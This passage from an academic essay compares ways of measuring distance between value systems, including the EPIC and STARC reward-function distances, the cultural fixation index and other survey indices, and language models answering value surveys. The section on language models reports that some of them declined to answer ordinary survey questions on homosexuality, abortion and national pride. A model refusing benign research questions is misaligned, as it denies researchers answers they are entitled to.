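Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, which removes such differences in two stages. The first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), for going from state s to state s′ by action a, with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the literacy example) and E is an average over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping has added a credit for reaching s′, the typical reward for leaving s′ is lower by a matching amount, and the two cancel in the formula. The second stage calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected functions and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Since correlation does not depend on scale, multiplying all the rewards by 100 does not change the distance. The distance is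 0 for equivalent functions, about 0.7 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

A one-off choice between four outcomes involves no shaping, so only the second stage matters. If each of the five systems scores its goods 4, 3, 2 and 1, then V1 and V2 have a correlation of 0.8 and a distance of 0.32, while V1 and V5 have a distance of 1. These distances equal the earlier Euclidean distances divided by 44.7.

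Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on small grids through which an agent moves. Two of their reward functions looked quite different but had a distance of 0, because one was a shaped and rescaled version of the other. Another two, called Path and Cliff, had the same best route as long as every move succeeded, but their distance was 0.27. Cliff has a penalty of 4 for falling off an edge, so when the agent might slip, a safer route is worth taking even though it brings a penalty of 1. Similarly, two communities with different value systems may behave identically while life is predictable and only discover in a crisis that one cares much more about avoiding the worst outcome.

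An EPIC distance also depends on which situations go into the comparison. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage that matched the true one except near a single state, where it gave a larger reward than for reaching the real goal. The distance between the two functions was 0.017 when the situations came from an agent moving at random and 0.00005 when they came from an expert heading straight for the goal. It rose to 0.397 for a mixture of the two, which sometimes reached that state. An agent trained on Mirage did very badly by the true reward. Similarly, two traditions may agree about every case that has come up so far and disagree completely about one that has not, such as whether parents may redesign their children's genes. A distance calculated from past cases would be close to zero, which is a particular concern when comparing futures centuries away.

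#### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of distances that also ignore how a function spreads points across an action's possible outcomes if the average is the same. For example, a reform might succeed half the time. One function gives 10 points for success and 0 for failure, and another gives 5 points either way. Both average 5, so switching between them never changes whether the reform is worth trying. STARC distances convert both functions to a standard form that removes shaping and differences of this kind, rescale them, and then measure the gap. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies (rules for what to do in each situation) in the same order.

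Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance puts both an upper and a lower limit on regret, the most that one function's holder could lose by following a change that the other function recommends. They show that EPIC guarantees neither limit in their sense. Across 49,152 pairs of randomly generated reward functions, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the matching version of STARC.

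Because of the extra step, however, a STARC distance requires a description of how the world responds to actions, which EPIC's definition does not. The two functions in the reform example are equivalent only while the odds are even. If the reform's chance of success rose to nine in ten, the first function would value it at 9 and the second still at 5. Skalse and colleagues do not regard this requirement as a serious limitation, because a programmer can use the environment in which the agent will operate. Nobody has such a description for the year 2500, so EPIC may suit long-run comparisons of value systems better despite its weaker guarantees.

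They also prove that any two distances with both guarantees agree to within constant factors, and conclude that nobody should expect to improve much on theirs. That is reasonable if the aim is to limit regret, but a diversity score needs closer agreement. For the five systems, every Euclidean distance is between 7 and 15 times the Kendall distance, so those two also agree to within constant factors. Yet the distances for three single swaps add up to half the distance for a complete reversal under Kendall, and to 95% of it under Euclidean.

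#### Later work

Both methods work best when the rewards are known for a large share of the possible steps, but real data often cover only a few. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, simulated a case in which EPIC's correction should always have given the same value. With 77% of the steps missing, the results had a standard deviation of 7.36. Their own distance, SRRD, averages only over steps likely to be in the data, and its results varied less. They also argue that STARC's standard form can take about as much computation as training an agent, which these distances were meant to avoid.

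*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) still uses EPIC, applying it to models that judge a robot's progress from images. But in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the EPIC distance to a reference reward was almost uncorrelated with the trained agents' performance (−0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another). In theory, a small distance guarantees similar conduct, but moderate distances seem to be little help in predicting which of two reward functions will work better in practice.

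For value systems, the more basic limitation is that these distances compare only conduct. A Kantian who keeps promises out of duty and a utilitarian who keeps them because trust is useful would be at distance zero if they agreed about what to do in every possible situation. That is acceptable if the goal is to preserve different ways of acting, but preserving different reasons for acting would require recording the reasons separately, for example as answers to yes/no questions.

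### Common descent

One could measure the distance between two traditions by how long ago they separated, instead of comparing what they hold now. Livermore mentions the time since a common ancestor as a natural distance between species. The equivalent for traditions is easy to calculate where the history is clear. If we date the break between Rome and Constantinople to 1054 and the start of the Reformation to 1517, then in 2026 Catholics and Lutherans are 509 years apart, and both are 972 years from the Eastern Orthodox.

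Among any three traditions on a family tree, the two largest distances are equal, like the two distances of 972 here. A distance with this property is called ultrametric. The Kendall distances in the table are not ultrametric, because V1 is 1 unit from both V2 and V3, while V2 and V3 are 2 units apart. No family tree could produce these three distances from the dates of its splits.

Time since a split is an unreliable guide to how much two traditions differ now, because traditions don't change at a steady rate and they influence one another. A rebel brought up in V1 can found a movement on V5, and the two would then be recently separated but as far apart as possible in content. Other sects split over leadership and keep their doctrines almost unchanged for centuries. Traditions also borrow, as when Thomas Aquinas built much of medieval Catholic ethics on Aristotle, who was not a Christian.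 Some traditions merge, as the American Unitarians and Universalists did in 1961, and a tradition with two parents has no single date of separation from its relatives.

Traditions that arose independently are also a problem for a distance based on descent, because they have no common ancestor whose date could be used to calculate it. Such a distance would not reflect similarities between them, such as the versions of the golden rule in Confucian and Jewish texts.

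Descent is most useful where contact is rare and records of what people value are poor. If settlements around distant stars had been out of touch for a thousand years, the date they separated might be the only evidence of how their values differed. It might also reflect differences that questionnaires had missed. But it would only be an estimate of how far their values had probably drifted, and two colonies founded with the same constitution and schoolbooks might have hardly drifted at all.

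## Distances estimated from surveys and behaviour

Researchers can test how well descent predicts differences in values among living people by surveying them. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, compared each country's distance from the United States in survey answers with its genetic distance. The correlation was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For linguistic distance, it was −0.17 by one method and 0.14 by another. Ancestry can be a misleading guide to culture. The people of Hong Kong, for example, are about forty times closer genetically to the people of mainland China than to the British, but after a long period of British rule they resemble both culturally.

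### The cultural fixation index

The survey distance in that comparison adapts the fixation index from population genetics. Muthukrishna and colleagues treat each survey question as a place in the genome and each answer as a gene variant. Their data come from the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples in many countries similar questions. They combined answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014. They kept questions about values, beliefs and behaviour that people could plausibly learn from one another, and dropped questions about age, sex and regional matters such as confidence in the North American Free Trade Agreement.

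People in some countries choose extreme answers more readily than people in others. To reduce this effect, the researchers merged "very important" with "rather important", did the same at the negative end, and limited each question to at most four answers. But merging the answers also makes a country where everyone agrees strongly look the same as one where everyone agrees mildly.

For each question, the index is

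F = (H_total − H_within) / H_total.

H_total is the chance that two people drawn from the combined population of both countries give different answers, and H_within is the chance for two people from the same country. Suppose two-thirds of one country and one-third of an equally large one say that children should be obedient. Two compatriots disagree 44% of the time and two people from the combined population 50% of the time, so F is 0.06/0.50, or about 0.11. The distance between the countries is the average of F over all questions. (The paper also prints a formula for questions with several answers that divides by the number of countries minus one. For two countries this doubles the result, so anyone reproducing the figures should check which version the code uses.)

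| Pair of countries | Distance |
|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 0.026 |
| United States and Great Britain | 0.046 |
| China and Vietnam | 0.057 |
| China and South Korea | 0.073 |
| United States and Japan | 0.115 |
| China and Japan | 0.118 |
| United States and China | 0.150 |
| United States and Egypt | 0.234 |
| Sweden and Colombia | 0.261 |
| China and Qatar | 0.262 |

The samples are large enough to make these distances precise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the distance between the United States and China runs from 0.146 to 0.155. The choice of questions affects the distances more than sampling error does. When Muthukrishna and colleagues recalculated the distances from a random half of the questions, distances from the United States changed by about 0.013 and distances from China by about 0.026. They call these deviations small, and the order of countries stayed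 much the same, but 0.026 is nearly half the distance between China and Vietnam.

Weitzman's recursion adds distances together, but the fixation index F is poorly suited to addition. Muthukrishna and colleagues warn that an index of 0.6 is not twice as large a difference as 0.3. If 60% of one country and 40% of another answer yes to a question, F is 0.04. If 80% and 20% do, the gap is three times as wide but F is 0.36, nine times as large. The published distances also break the triangle inequality. Sweden is 0.115 from the United States and Colombia is 0.102 from it. These add up to 0.217, which is less than the direct distance of 0.261 between Sweden and Colombia.

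Taking the square root of every distance fixes both problems in these examples and seems a sensible first step before computing a diversity score. It would also change the score a lot. In the published figures, Egypt is nine times as far from the United States as Canada is, but after taking square roots it is three times as far.

Two populations can have a low index even when they have no answers in common. Suppose a question has twenty possible answers, and the people of one country are spread evenly over ten of them while the people of another are spread evenly over the other ten. F is only 0.05, because two people from the same country disagree 90% of the time. With the limit of four answers, F is at least one third when two countries have no answer in common.

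The index has the opposite problem with unanimous groups. If everyone in one country holds V1 and everyone in another holds V2, the two countries agree on five of the six questions about which of two goods comes first, and F is zero divided by zero on those five. A researcher who skips those questions gets a distance of 1, the same as between V1 and V5. Counting them as zero gives 1/6, which is the Kendall distance divided by its maximum. The index therefore suits mixed populations, while the Kendall distance is better for comparing single value systems.

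### What other measures leave out

Business researchers often use the Kogut–Singh index, which is calculated from Hofstede's country scores. Hofstede drew his original scores from surveys of IBM staff between 1967 and 1973. The index takes the squared difference between two countries' scores on each dimension, divides it by that dimension's variance across all countries, and averages the results. Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on individualism and look similar on most other dimensions, so the index puts them close together. But Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that Brazilians disagree with one another much more than Turks do, which a comparison of averages cannot show.

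The choice of dimensions also affects how closely distance measures agree. With Hofstede's four original dimensions, a country's Kogut–Singh distance from China had a correlation of 0.01 with its fixation distance from China. Adding his two later dimensions, long-term orientation and indulgence, raised the correlation to 0.37.

The Inglehart–Welzel map plots each country as a point on a plane. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), it uses ten indicators from the World Values Survey: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, attitudes to homosexuality and to abortion, national pride, and indices of post-materialism and autonomy. Factor analysis, which summarizes many correlated answers in a few numbers, reduces the ten indicators to two scores. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values,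 and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. A country's position is the average of its residents' scores.

That procedure loses information in two ways. Countries that answer the ten questions differently can end up at the same point and, as with any national average, a polarized country can look like a moderate one.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes people by how much importance they give to ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Of the measures in this section, these profiles are the most similar to the profiles of weights described earlier, and they record priorities instead of opinions on current issues. But they leave out the content of the values. A devout Catholic and a devout Hindu who both care a great deal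 about following their religion's customs get the same score for tradition, although those customs differ and are sometimes incompatible.

National averages of these profiles also don't show which values occur together in the same person. To address this, *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) proposes describing a culture by how many of its people hold each pattern of priorities, which is much closer to a list of value systems.

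### How much disagreement lies within countries

The share of variation in values that lies within countries is probably even higher than the 80% that Taras and colleagues estimated. Desmet and colleagues calculated a fixation index across 76 countries and found that only 7.4% of the variation in survey answers lies between countries. The figure for ethnic groups within a country is 1.2%. They also found that two random residents of the same country give different answers to a random question 53% of the time on average, ranging from 43% in Jordan to 60% in Zambia. These figures imply that two people picked from anywhere in the 76 countries would disagree about 57% of the time, only slightly more often than two people from the same country.

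Regions within a large country can differ as much as separate countries do. Muthukrishna and colleagues found an average distance of 0.11 between regions of India, almost the same as the distance between the United States and Japan. The average was 0.09 between regions of the European Union, 0.05 within China and 0.01 within the United States.

A distance between national averages therefore predicts little about how two individuals differ on a single question. Suppose the answers form a bell curve of the same width in every country and 7.4% of the variation lies between countries. For a typical pair of countries, a random person from the higher-scoring one would outscore a random person from the other only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

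National differences matter even when they are small on each question, because they add up across many questions. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained a program to predict which of two countries a respondent came from, using up to 189 questions from one wave of the World Values Survey. They trained it on three-quarters of the respondents and tested it on the rest. When one of the two countries was the United States, its accuracy averaged 95.5%. With only ten questions on Schwartz's values, it was right 73% of the time for the United States and Japan, 75% for the United States and China, and 82% for Japan and China.

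Liew and colleagues treat this accuracy as a distance, since countries that are easier to tell apart should be further apart. Across 60 countries, it correlated with the fixation index at 0.76 for distances from the United States and 0.63 for distances from China. The two measures agree fairly well overall, but they place some countries very differently. On the fixation index, India is closer to the United States than Japan is (0.093 against 0.115), while on Liew and colleagues' measure India is one of the four countries furthest from the United States.

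Accuracy has two drawbacks as a distance for diversity scores. It cannot exceed 100%, and it reached 100% for one country paired with China, so a pair that differed more would get the same distance. A program can also achieve high accuracy by relying on one question. In half the comparisons with the United States, the most useful question was whether people had signed a petition, which surely depends on opportunity as well as values. In most comparisons with China, it was a question about religion, which probably explains why China comes out closer to Spain and Sweden than to Malaysia.

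The small share of variation between countries is mildly reassuring for preservation, because most of the present disagreement on any one question would remain even if only the population of a single typical country survived. Weitzman diversity could still fall sharply, because a rare combination of answers may exist in only one place, and the measure gives it full weight however few people hold it.

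### Whether a question means the same thing in two places

All these measures assume that people who give different answers have different values. Such comparisons are justified when a question has measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying value tend to give the same answer wherever they live. Suppose a survey asks people how proud they are of their nationality. In a country where talk of national pride reminds people of a dictatorship, they may report less pride than equally patriotic people elsewhere. The survey would then show a distance between two populations that care about their countries equally.

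Researchers usually test for invariance by fitting a statistical model in which an underlying value influences the answers to several questions. They first check whether the same questions belong together in every country, and then whether the underlying value affects each answer equally strongly across countries. Comparing national averages also requires that people in different countries who hold the value equally strongly give the same answers on average, and value surveys often fail this test.

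*Chapter 3 Measurement Invariance*, part of an online guide to survey methods, lists several measures that failed tests of measurement invariance. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz concluded in 2008 that average scores for human values in the European Social Survey may not be comparable across all countries. Lomazzi reached a similar result in 2017 for attitudes to gender roles in the World Values Survey, and measures of support for democracy in that survey also failed. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018) tested an index that political scientists use to explain why some countries are more democratic than others. The index was not invariant across countries or larger cultural zones, and it mixed several different kinds of value.

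Researchers disagree about how much these failures matter. Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that they are inconclusive and have no important consequences. They treat an index of values as a sum of chosen components, which need not rise and fall together as symptoms of one underlying attitude would. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) replies that Welzel and colleagues gave too little theoretical justification for this approach and ignored its disadvantages for checking whether an index works.

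The critics have the better case when an index is used to score diversity, because a distance between value systems has to come from differences in values. Adding up the index's components does not help if one of them means something different in another country. An index may still predict which countries are democratic even if people understand its questions differently, and that is good enough for some political science.

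Evidence also suggests that people in different countries understand value words in much the same way. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* asked people for examples of particular values. The examples mostly varied more within countries than between them, and people could reliably match most examples from another country to the right value. This is compatible with the failed tests, since people can agree about what counts as benevolence and still differ in how readily they call it "very important". Fischer and Schwartz ruled out such answering habits as an explanation for the broad agreement they had found across countries.

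A practical response is to calculate each distance with and without the questions that fail. If China and Vietnam stay close either way, those questions are not responsible for the result.

### Checking the answers against behaviour

Muthukrishna and colleagues checked their distances against records of behaviour, which depend less on wording. People in countries culturally further from the United States tended to return lost wallets containing no money less often (a correlation of −0.53) and to give blood without pay less often (−0.50). Diplomats from those countries, who were immune from sanctions, tended to leave more parking tickets unpaid in New York (0.40).

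These correlations are moderate, and national wealth could account for part of them. Distances from China predicted the same behaviour less well, with correlations of 0.32 for wallets, −0.34 for blood donation and 0.14 for parking tickets. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that Americans may be unusual in these respects, or that Western researchers may have chosen to study traits in which Western countries stand out. Either way, the results show that survey distances are related to conduct, but not that a country twice as far away behaves twice as differently.

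A researcher could also use behaviour alone to measure distance. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* estimates similarity from Facebook users' interests in food and drink. Such data cover huge numbers of people, but two populations with the same tastes in food and drink can still disagree about everything in the five-system example.

### Language models on the same scales

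Researchers have also given value surveys to large language models. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models, several of them small or old by 2026, the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They used thirty versions of the instructions, combining three tones with ten descriptions of the person the model should answer as, and repeated one version ten times to measure random variation.

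Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were in the self-expression half. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 2.4 units apart, a gap comparable to those between countries. But a change of tone alone moved another model, Mistral-7B, by the same amount.

For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad compared this instability with the spread of answers across models. The instability was larger in 49 of 117 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. The remaining two models had no position because Llama3.1-8B refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused to answer about national pride.

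On this evidence, a distance between two models estimated from a single wording of the questions is close to useless. A serious estimate would need many wordings and a margin of error. Nguyen and Ahmad add that even answers that stayed the same across wordings would not show that the survey measures the same thing in a model as in a person. They asked every question in English, and the models might have answered differently in Chinese or Arabic.

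Other researchers use language models to estimate distances between human populations. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how similarly each of three models represents different countries internally and compared the results with distances from the World Values Survey for 903 pairs of countries. The correlations with the survey ranged from 0.28 to 0.52, compared with 0.25 for geographical distance alone.

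*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared where four models placed 40 countries with those countries' latest survey coordinates. The average error ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand, but the models were unreliable about how countries had changed, which is a serious weakness if researchers want to use them to estimate future distances.

### From present populations to value systems

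A distance estimated from surveys describes value systems at the time people were surveyed, and it can change considerably. When the World Values Survey first asked Australians which qualities children should learn, 39% named obedience, and in the most recent survey 18% did. In Pakistan, the figure rose from 32% to 49%. Within about forty years, the gap between the two countries went from 7 points, with Australia higher, to 31 points, with Pakistan higher. Even an updated set of distances can mix answers from different years. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* recalculated the fixation index with newer answers where they existed and kept the older figures for the remaining countries.

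A country's population also includes people with different value systems, so the distance between Sweden and Colombia is a distance between two mixtures of values that no individual holds. But the World Values Survey records each respondent's answers separately, so a researcher could look for patterns of answers that recur in many countries, treat each pattern as one value system and measure the distances between them. These distances would suit Weitzman's method much better than distances between countries.

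No survey can measure the distance to a value system that nobody holds yet. Survey questions also come from present disputes, such as divorce and abortion, so distances based on the answers miss disagreements about issues that have not yet come up, as does an EPIC distance calculated from past cases.

Existing data can still help test a formula before anyone applies it to the future. A formula for distances between populations should put the United States closer to Canada than to Egypt. If it doesn't, we have little reason to trust it on populations that nobody can survey. Passing this test is weaker evidence, because a formula can work well for the values people hold today and fail for values that differ in ways no questionnaire has covered.

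## Why no distance is neutral between value systems

A distance formula can pass every test on present-day countries and still depend on someone's view of which differences matter. For example, a theist and a secularist may disagree about the distances between a devout socialist, an atheist socialist and a devout libertarian. The theist may think the two socialists are very far apart because God plays no part in the atheist's values. The secularist may see the socialists as two people who vote the same way but differ in religious practice, and may think the libertarian is further from both. If one future keeps only the two socialists and another keeps only the two believers, the theist will call the first more diverse and the secularist will choose the second, even if they agree on every fact about all three people.

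### Choosing and weighting the questions

Baumgärtner (2007), in *Why the measurement of species diversity requires prior value judgements*, argues that measuring biodiversity requires earlier value judgments about biodiversity and its role. The conventional wisdom is that researchers can measure diversity without value judgments and only then ask what it is worth. The problem is worse for value systems, because whoever chooses the weights already holds one of the systems being compared.

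Different weights can reverse the result for the five rankings. On the Kendall distance, which counts disagreements about all six pairs of goods equally, Future A scores 6, the distance between V1 and V5. Future B scores 4, because V1 and V4 are 2 apart and V2 and V3 each add 1. Suppose someone thinks the major conflicts in history have been between liberty and welfare and between tradition and knowledge, and therefore counts a disagreement about either pair three times. V1 and V5 are then 10 apart, so Future A scores 10. V1 and V4 disagree about exactly those two pairs, so they are 6 apart, and V2 and V3 each add 3, which gives Future B a score of 12. If those two pairs count double instead, both futures score 8.

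Equal weights don't avoid the choice, since someone still has to write the questions. Suppose we let every possible property count instead. There are 32 ways to divide five systems into those that have a property and those that lack it, and any two systems are on opposite sides in exactly 16 of them. V1 is then as far from V2 as from V5. Satosi Watanabe proved the general result in 1969. With this completely neutral distance, Future A scores 16 and Future B scores 48, so the score again depends only on the number of value systems, which is the problem distances were supposed to solve.

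A distance can be neutral between the answers to a question, but its weights must favour disagreement about some questions over disagreement about others. If we give religion a heavy weight, we raise the score of a future that contains both believers and atheists, but not of one that contains only believers. It seems, then, that a secularist could accept the theist's weights without conceding anything about God. The heavy weight does, however, favour futures in which people still disagree about religion over futures in which they disagree about property.

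### Amounts and orderings

People who can't agree on the size of a difference may still agree on which of two differences is larger. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, expect most biologists to accept that a chimpanzee and a bee are more dissimilar than a trout and a salmon, but doubt that they would call the first pair exactly twice as dissimilar. Similarly, almost everyone would put V1 further from V5 than from V2, but few people would insist that it is six times as far.

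Weitzman's score needs judgments about the ratios between distances, not just their order. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, distinguish the two kinds of judgment by how we can change the numbers without losing information. If distances are on a ratio scale, like lengths, we can multiply all of them by the same positive number. Weitzman's scores then change in proportion, and the futures keep their order. If only the order of the distances is meaningful, we can replace them with any other numbers in the same order.

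Taking square roots is one such replacement. The Kendall distances of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 become 1, 1.41, 2, 2.24 and 2.45, which keeps them in the same order. Future A now scores 2.45 and Future B scores 1.41 + 1 + 1 = 3.41, so B now ranks as more diverse. Someone who trusts only the ordering has no reason to prefer the original distances to their square roots, so they can't say which future is more diverse.

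However, we need much less than a full scale to decide between these two futures. Future A ranks higher whenever a complete reversal counts for more than one double swap plus two single swaps. If a double swap counts as two single ones, this means V1 and V5 must differ more than four times as much as V1 and V2. Some people will have a definite opinion about whether they do, even if they could never fill in the whole table of distances. People with no opinion on this can't yet rank the two futures.

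Orderings also cause problems earlier, when we combine several respects of comparison into one distance. Suppose we compare three foreign traditions, X, Y and Z, with our own.

| Respect | Closest to ours | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | X | Y | Z |
| Religion | Y | Z | X |
| Family life | Z | X | Y |

Value system X can be closer than Y to a fourth system in two respects out of three, while Y is closer than Z in two and Z is closer than X in two. "Closer in most respects" then gives a cycle instead of a ranking. *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (Morreau, 2010) uses an example of this form to argue against the idea that things have an overall similarity at all. We could avoid the cycle by ranking the respects by importance, but if politics ranked above religion, the slightest difference in politics would outweigh any difference in religion. Morreau adapts Kenneth Arrow's theorem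 about voting to conclude that any rule that meets some reasonable conditions for combining the orderings from each respect has a "dictator", a single respect that always overrides the rest.

Kroedel and Huber, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, reply that the theorem applies only if we know nothing but the ordering within each respect. With richer measurements, a large difference in religion can outweigh a small one in politics. They also think that when two respects seem impossible to compare, the cause is ordinary vagueness. By their argument, the theorem doesn't apply to Weitzman's method, because the method uses numbers. But adding up those numbers requires weights, and the theist and the secularist will disagree about them.

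### Comparing only the most dissimilar pairs

Bervoets and Gravel's own rule, the comparison of most dissimilar pairs mentioned earlier, uses nothing but the ordering, so Future A beats Future B whether or not we take square roots. They prove that no other consistent ranking of sets meets three conditions:

1. Two-member sets have the same order as the dissimilarities of the pairs in them.
2. Adding members never makes a set less diverse.
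3. If a set is at least as diverse as any two of three separate groups put together, it is at least as diverse as all three put together, and the same holds for "more diverse".

The third condition causes the trouble, because it stops small differences from adding up. Future B can be split into three groups, with V1 and V2 together, V3 alone, and V4 alone. With square-root distances, Future A scores 2.45, while any two of these groups combined score at most 2.41. The condition then requires Future A to count as more diverse than all of Future B, even though Future B scores 3.41. Weitzman's method breaks the condition here, which seems right, because four systems that differ a little in different ways may well have more diversity between them than one would expect from looking at any three.

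Bervoets and Gravel admit that their rule gives "veto power" to the two most dissimilar members. They describe a variant that breaks ties by comparing the second most dissimilar pair, then the third, and so on. Under that variant, a future with all five systems beats Future A instead of tying with it, but the most dissimilar pair keeps its veto. Twelve of the 24 possible rankings put liberty above welfare, and no two of those twelve are exact opposites, so a future that kept all twelve would still lose to one with only V1 and V5.

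A more cautious approach is to compare two futures only when one dominates the other. *Ordinal Distance, Dominance, and the Measurement of Diversity* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2008) considers a class of rules for comparing the diversity of sets. A simple test for dominance is to match the members of one future with those of the other and check whether every pair in the first is at least as far apart as the matching pair in the second. Suppose V5 replaces V3 in Future B. V3 was 1, 2 and 1 units from V1, V2 and V4, while V5 is 6, 5 and 4 units from them, and the other distances stay the same. The new version of Future B therefore dominates the old one and has a higher Weitzman score. Its score would still be higher if we replaced the distances with any other numbers in the same order. Many pairs of futures, including Future A and Future B, can't be compared this way.

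Ammann and Puppe's models for groups of rankings require even less, because they show only whether adding a ranking makes the group more diverse, not by how much. The answer still depends on a value judgment about which features to compare. If V2 joins V1 and V5, diversity doesn't increase under two of their models, because V2 brings no new first choice and no new order between any two goods. It does increase under a model that compares exact positions, because only V2 puts knowledge third.

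### Systems without shared concepts

Bossert and colleagues suggest that we can judge the similarity of two political parties by their positions on important issues, such as tax, education, the environment and defence. That works because parties in one country answer the same questions. But a community with no state and no money has no position on tax policy, and a people who regard keeping their ancestors' customs as the only real freedom could not rank liberty against tradition.

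The usual ways of handling missing answers can give very different distances between the same two traditions. Suppose a questionnaire has ten questions, only six of which both traditions can answer, and they disagree on three of those six. If we leave out the other four questions, the distance is three out of six, or 0.5. If we count the four as disagreements, the distance is 0.7, and if we count them as agreements, it is 0.3.

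The choice of concepts can even change which of two systems is nearer to a third. Suppose we compare V1, V2, V3 and V4 by asking whether liberty comes before welfare and whether tradition comes before knowledge. V1's holders say yes to both, V2's only to the first, V3's only to the second, and V4's to neither, so V1 is closer to V3 than to V4. Another people might ask the first question but have no words for the second. Instead, they ask whether an outlook is "whole", a word they apply to V1 and V4 but not to V2 or V3. Their two questions identify each of the four systems as precisely as ours do, but V1 now differs from V3 on both questions and from V4 on only one, so it is closer to V4.

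We might object that "whole" is an artificial concept that combines two real ones. Speakers of the other language could say the same of "tradition before knowledge", which in their language applies to outlooks that are both liberty-first and whole, or neither. Taking square roots preserved the order of the distances, but a change of concepts doesn't, so a purely ordinal method doesn't protect against it.

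Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about particular cases. People without a common moral vocabulary can still say whether someone may leave a sick parent to take work in another town, or whether a village should take in strangers during a famine. Researchers can measure distance from their answers without translating "liberty". This is probably the best available method for traditions that developed separately, although the surveyed societies described earlier seem to share enough value words to need it less. But the same act can mean different things. One person may stay with the parent out of love and another because they believe the dead are watching, and a list of verdicts won't show the difference.

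A researcher could also count a missing concept as a difference, for example by asking whether a tradition has the idea of an individual right. That seems better than leaving a blank, but it raises the distance between unfamiliar traditions and our own. The researcher should therefore check how much of a high score comes from such questions.

### Questions nobody has asked yet

A scholar writing a questionnaire on values in 1700 might have asked about the sacraments and the divine right of kings, but would not have asked about embryo research or climate change. Today's questionnaires presumably have similar gaps, so two value systems that look identical now could turn out to be far apart.

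Weitzman's study of cranes had a milder form of this problem. His distances come from DNA, and he says that they are only loosely related to differences in body and behaviour, and that even this is controversial. Still, preserving varied DNA may preserve varied traits that nobody has noticed. One could similarly hope that traditions that differ a great deal on today's questions will also differ on future ones.

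How much this helps depends on how the unknown differences relate to the known ones. If they are proportional, every distance grows by the same factor and Future A still scores higher than Future B. If they are unrelated, new questions might add about the same amount, k, to every distance. Future A then scores 6 + k and Future B scores 4 + 3k, so Future B scores higher when k is more than 1. In this second case, the unknown differences favor the future with more systems, however similar those systems look now.

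The truth is probably somewhere between the two assumptions. Attitudes to embryo research have partly followed older religious divisions, which supports the first assumption, but people of the same faith have also disagreed about it. Anyone who uses a distance for the far future should at least calculate how large k would have to be to reverse the result. Here k would only have to be the size of a single swap, so Future A's lead is fragile.

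### Weitzman's reply to critics

In a footnote to the crane paper, Weitzman says that critics of his genetic distances are in fairness obliged to propose better ones, which the rest of the method could then use. He starts from the premise that nobody can measure the diversity of a collection without first comparing pairs of its members.

This is a good reply to someone who shares the goal. A foundation with money to record only three of ten dying traditions will choose three, and if it refuses to discuss distances, it will probably rely on an unexamined one. The reply is weaker against someone who doubts that "the most diverse set of values" means anything definite. That critic has no better distance to offer, but doesn't need one to question whether there is anything to measure.

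Weitzman's premise about pairs also needs a qualification, because we can compare some distances without having a number for every pair. Suppose we know that each disagreement about two goods adds to the distance, but not how much. V1 must still be further from V4 than from V2, because it disagrees with V4 about everything it disagrees with V2 about, plus liberty and welfare. But we can't tell whether V1 is further from V2 or from V3. The ten distances between the five systems allow 45 comparisons, and 26 of them have the same result whatever the weights are.

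Morreau accepts that such cases are easy but thinks they are too rare to support the ways philosophers use overall similarity. They do support some conclusions about futures, though. V1 and V5 are the most distant pair of the five under any positive weights. A future that keeps all five systems scores higher than both Future A and Future B, since adding a system at a positive distance from the others always raises Weitzman's score. But the easy cases don't settle the choice between Future A and Future B, which is the kind of choice for which people would most want a measure.

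Some sceptics about biodiversity conclude from the number of competing measures that the concept is useless. Bocchi, in *Biodiversity Skepticism and Measurement Practices*, replies that they assume, without saying so, that measurements simply reflect a concept and that defining a concept affects how it is measured but not the reverse. Scientists often refine a concept while learning to measure it. Physicists, for instance, used thermometers that gave conflicting readings long before they had a satisfactory theory of temperature. Value systems may not follow the same path, because the thermometers' makers did not disagree about which kinds of heat were important.

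### Using several distances at once

The practical response is to calculate the score with several distances, preferably including some chosen by people who disagree about the weights. The table shows the results for Future A, Future B, and Future B with V5 in place of V3. The Euclidean distances use weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, as before.

| Distance | Future A | Future B | Future B with V5 replacing V3 |
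|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Total places moved | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Top good only (same 0, different 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
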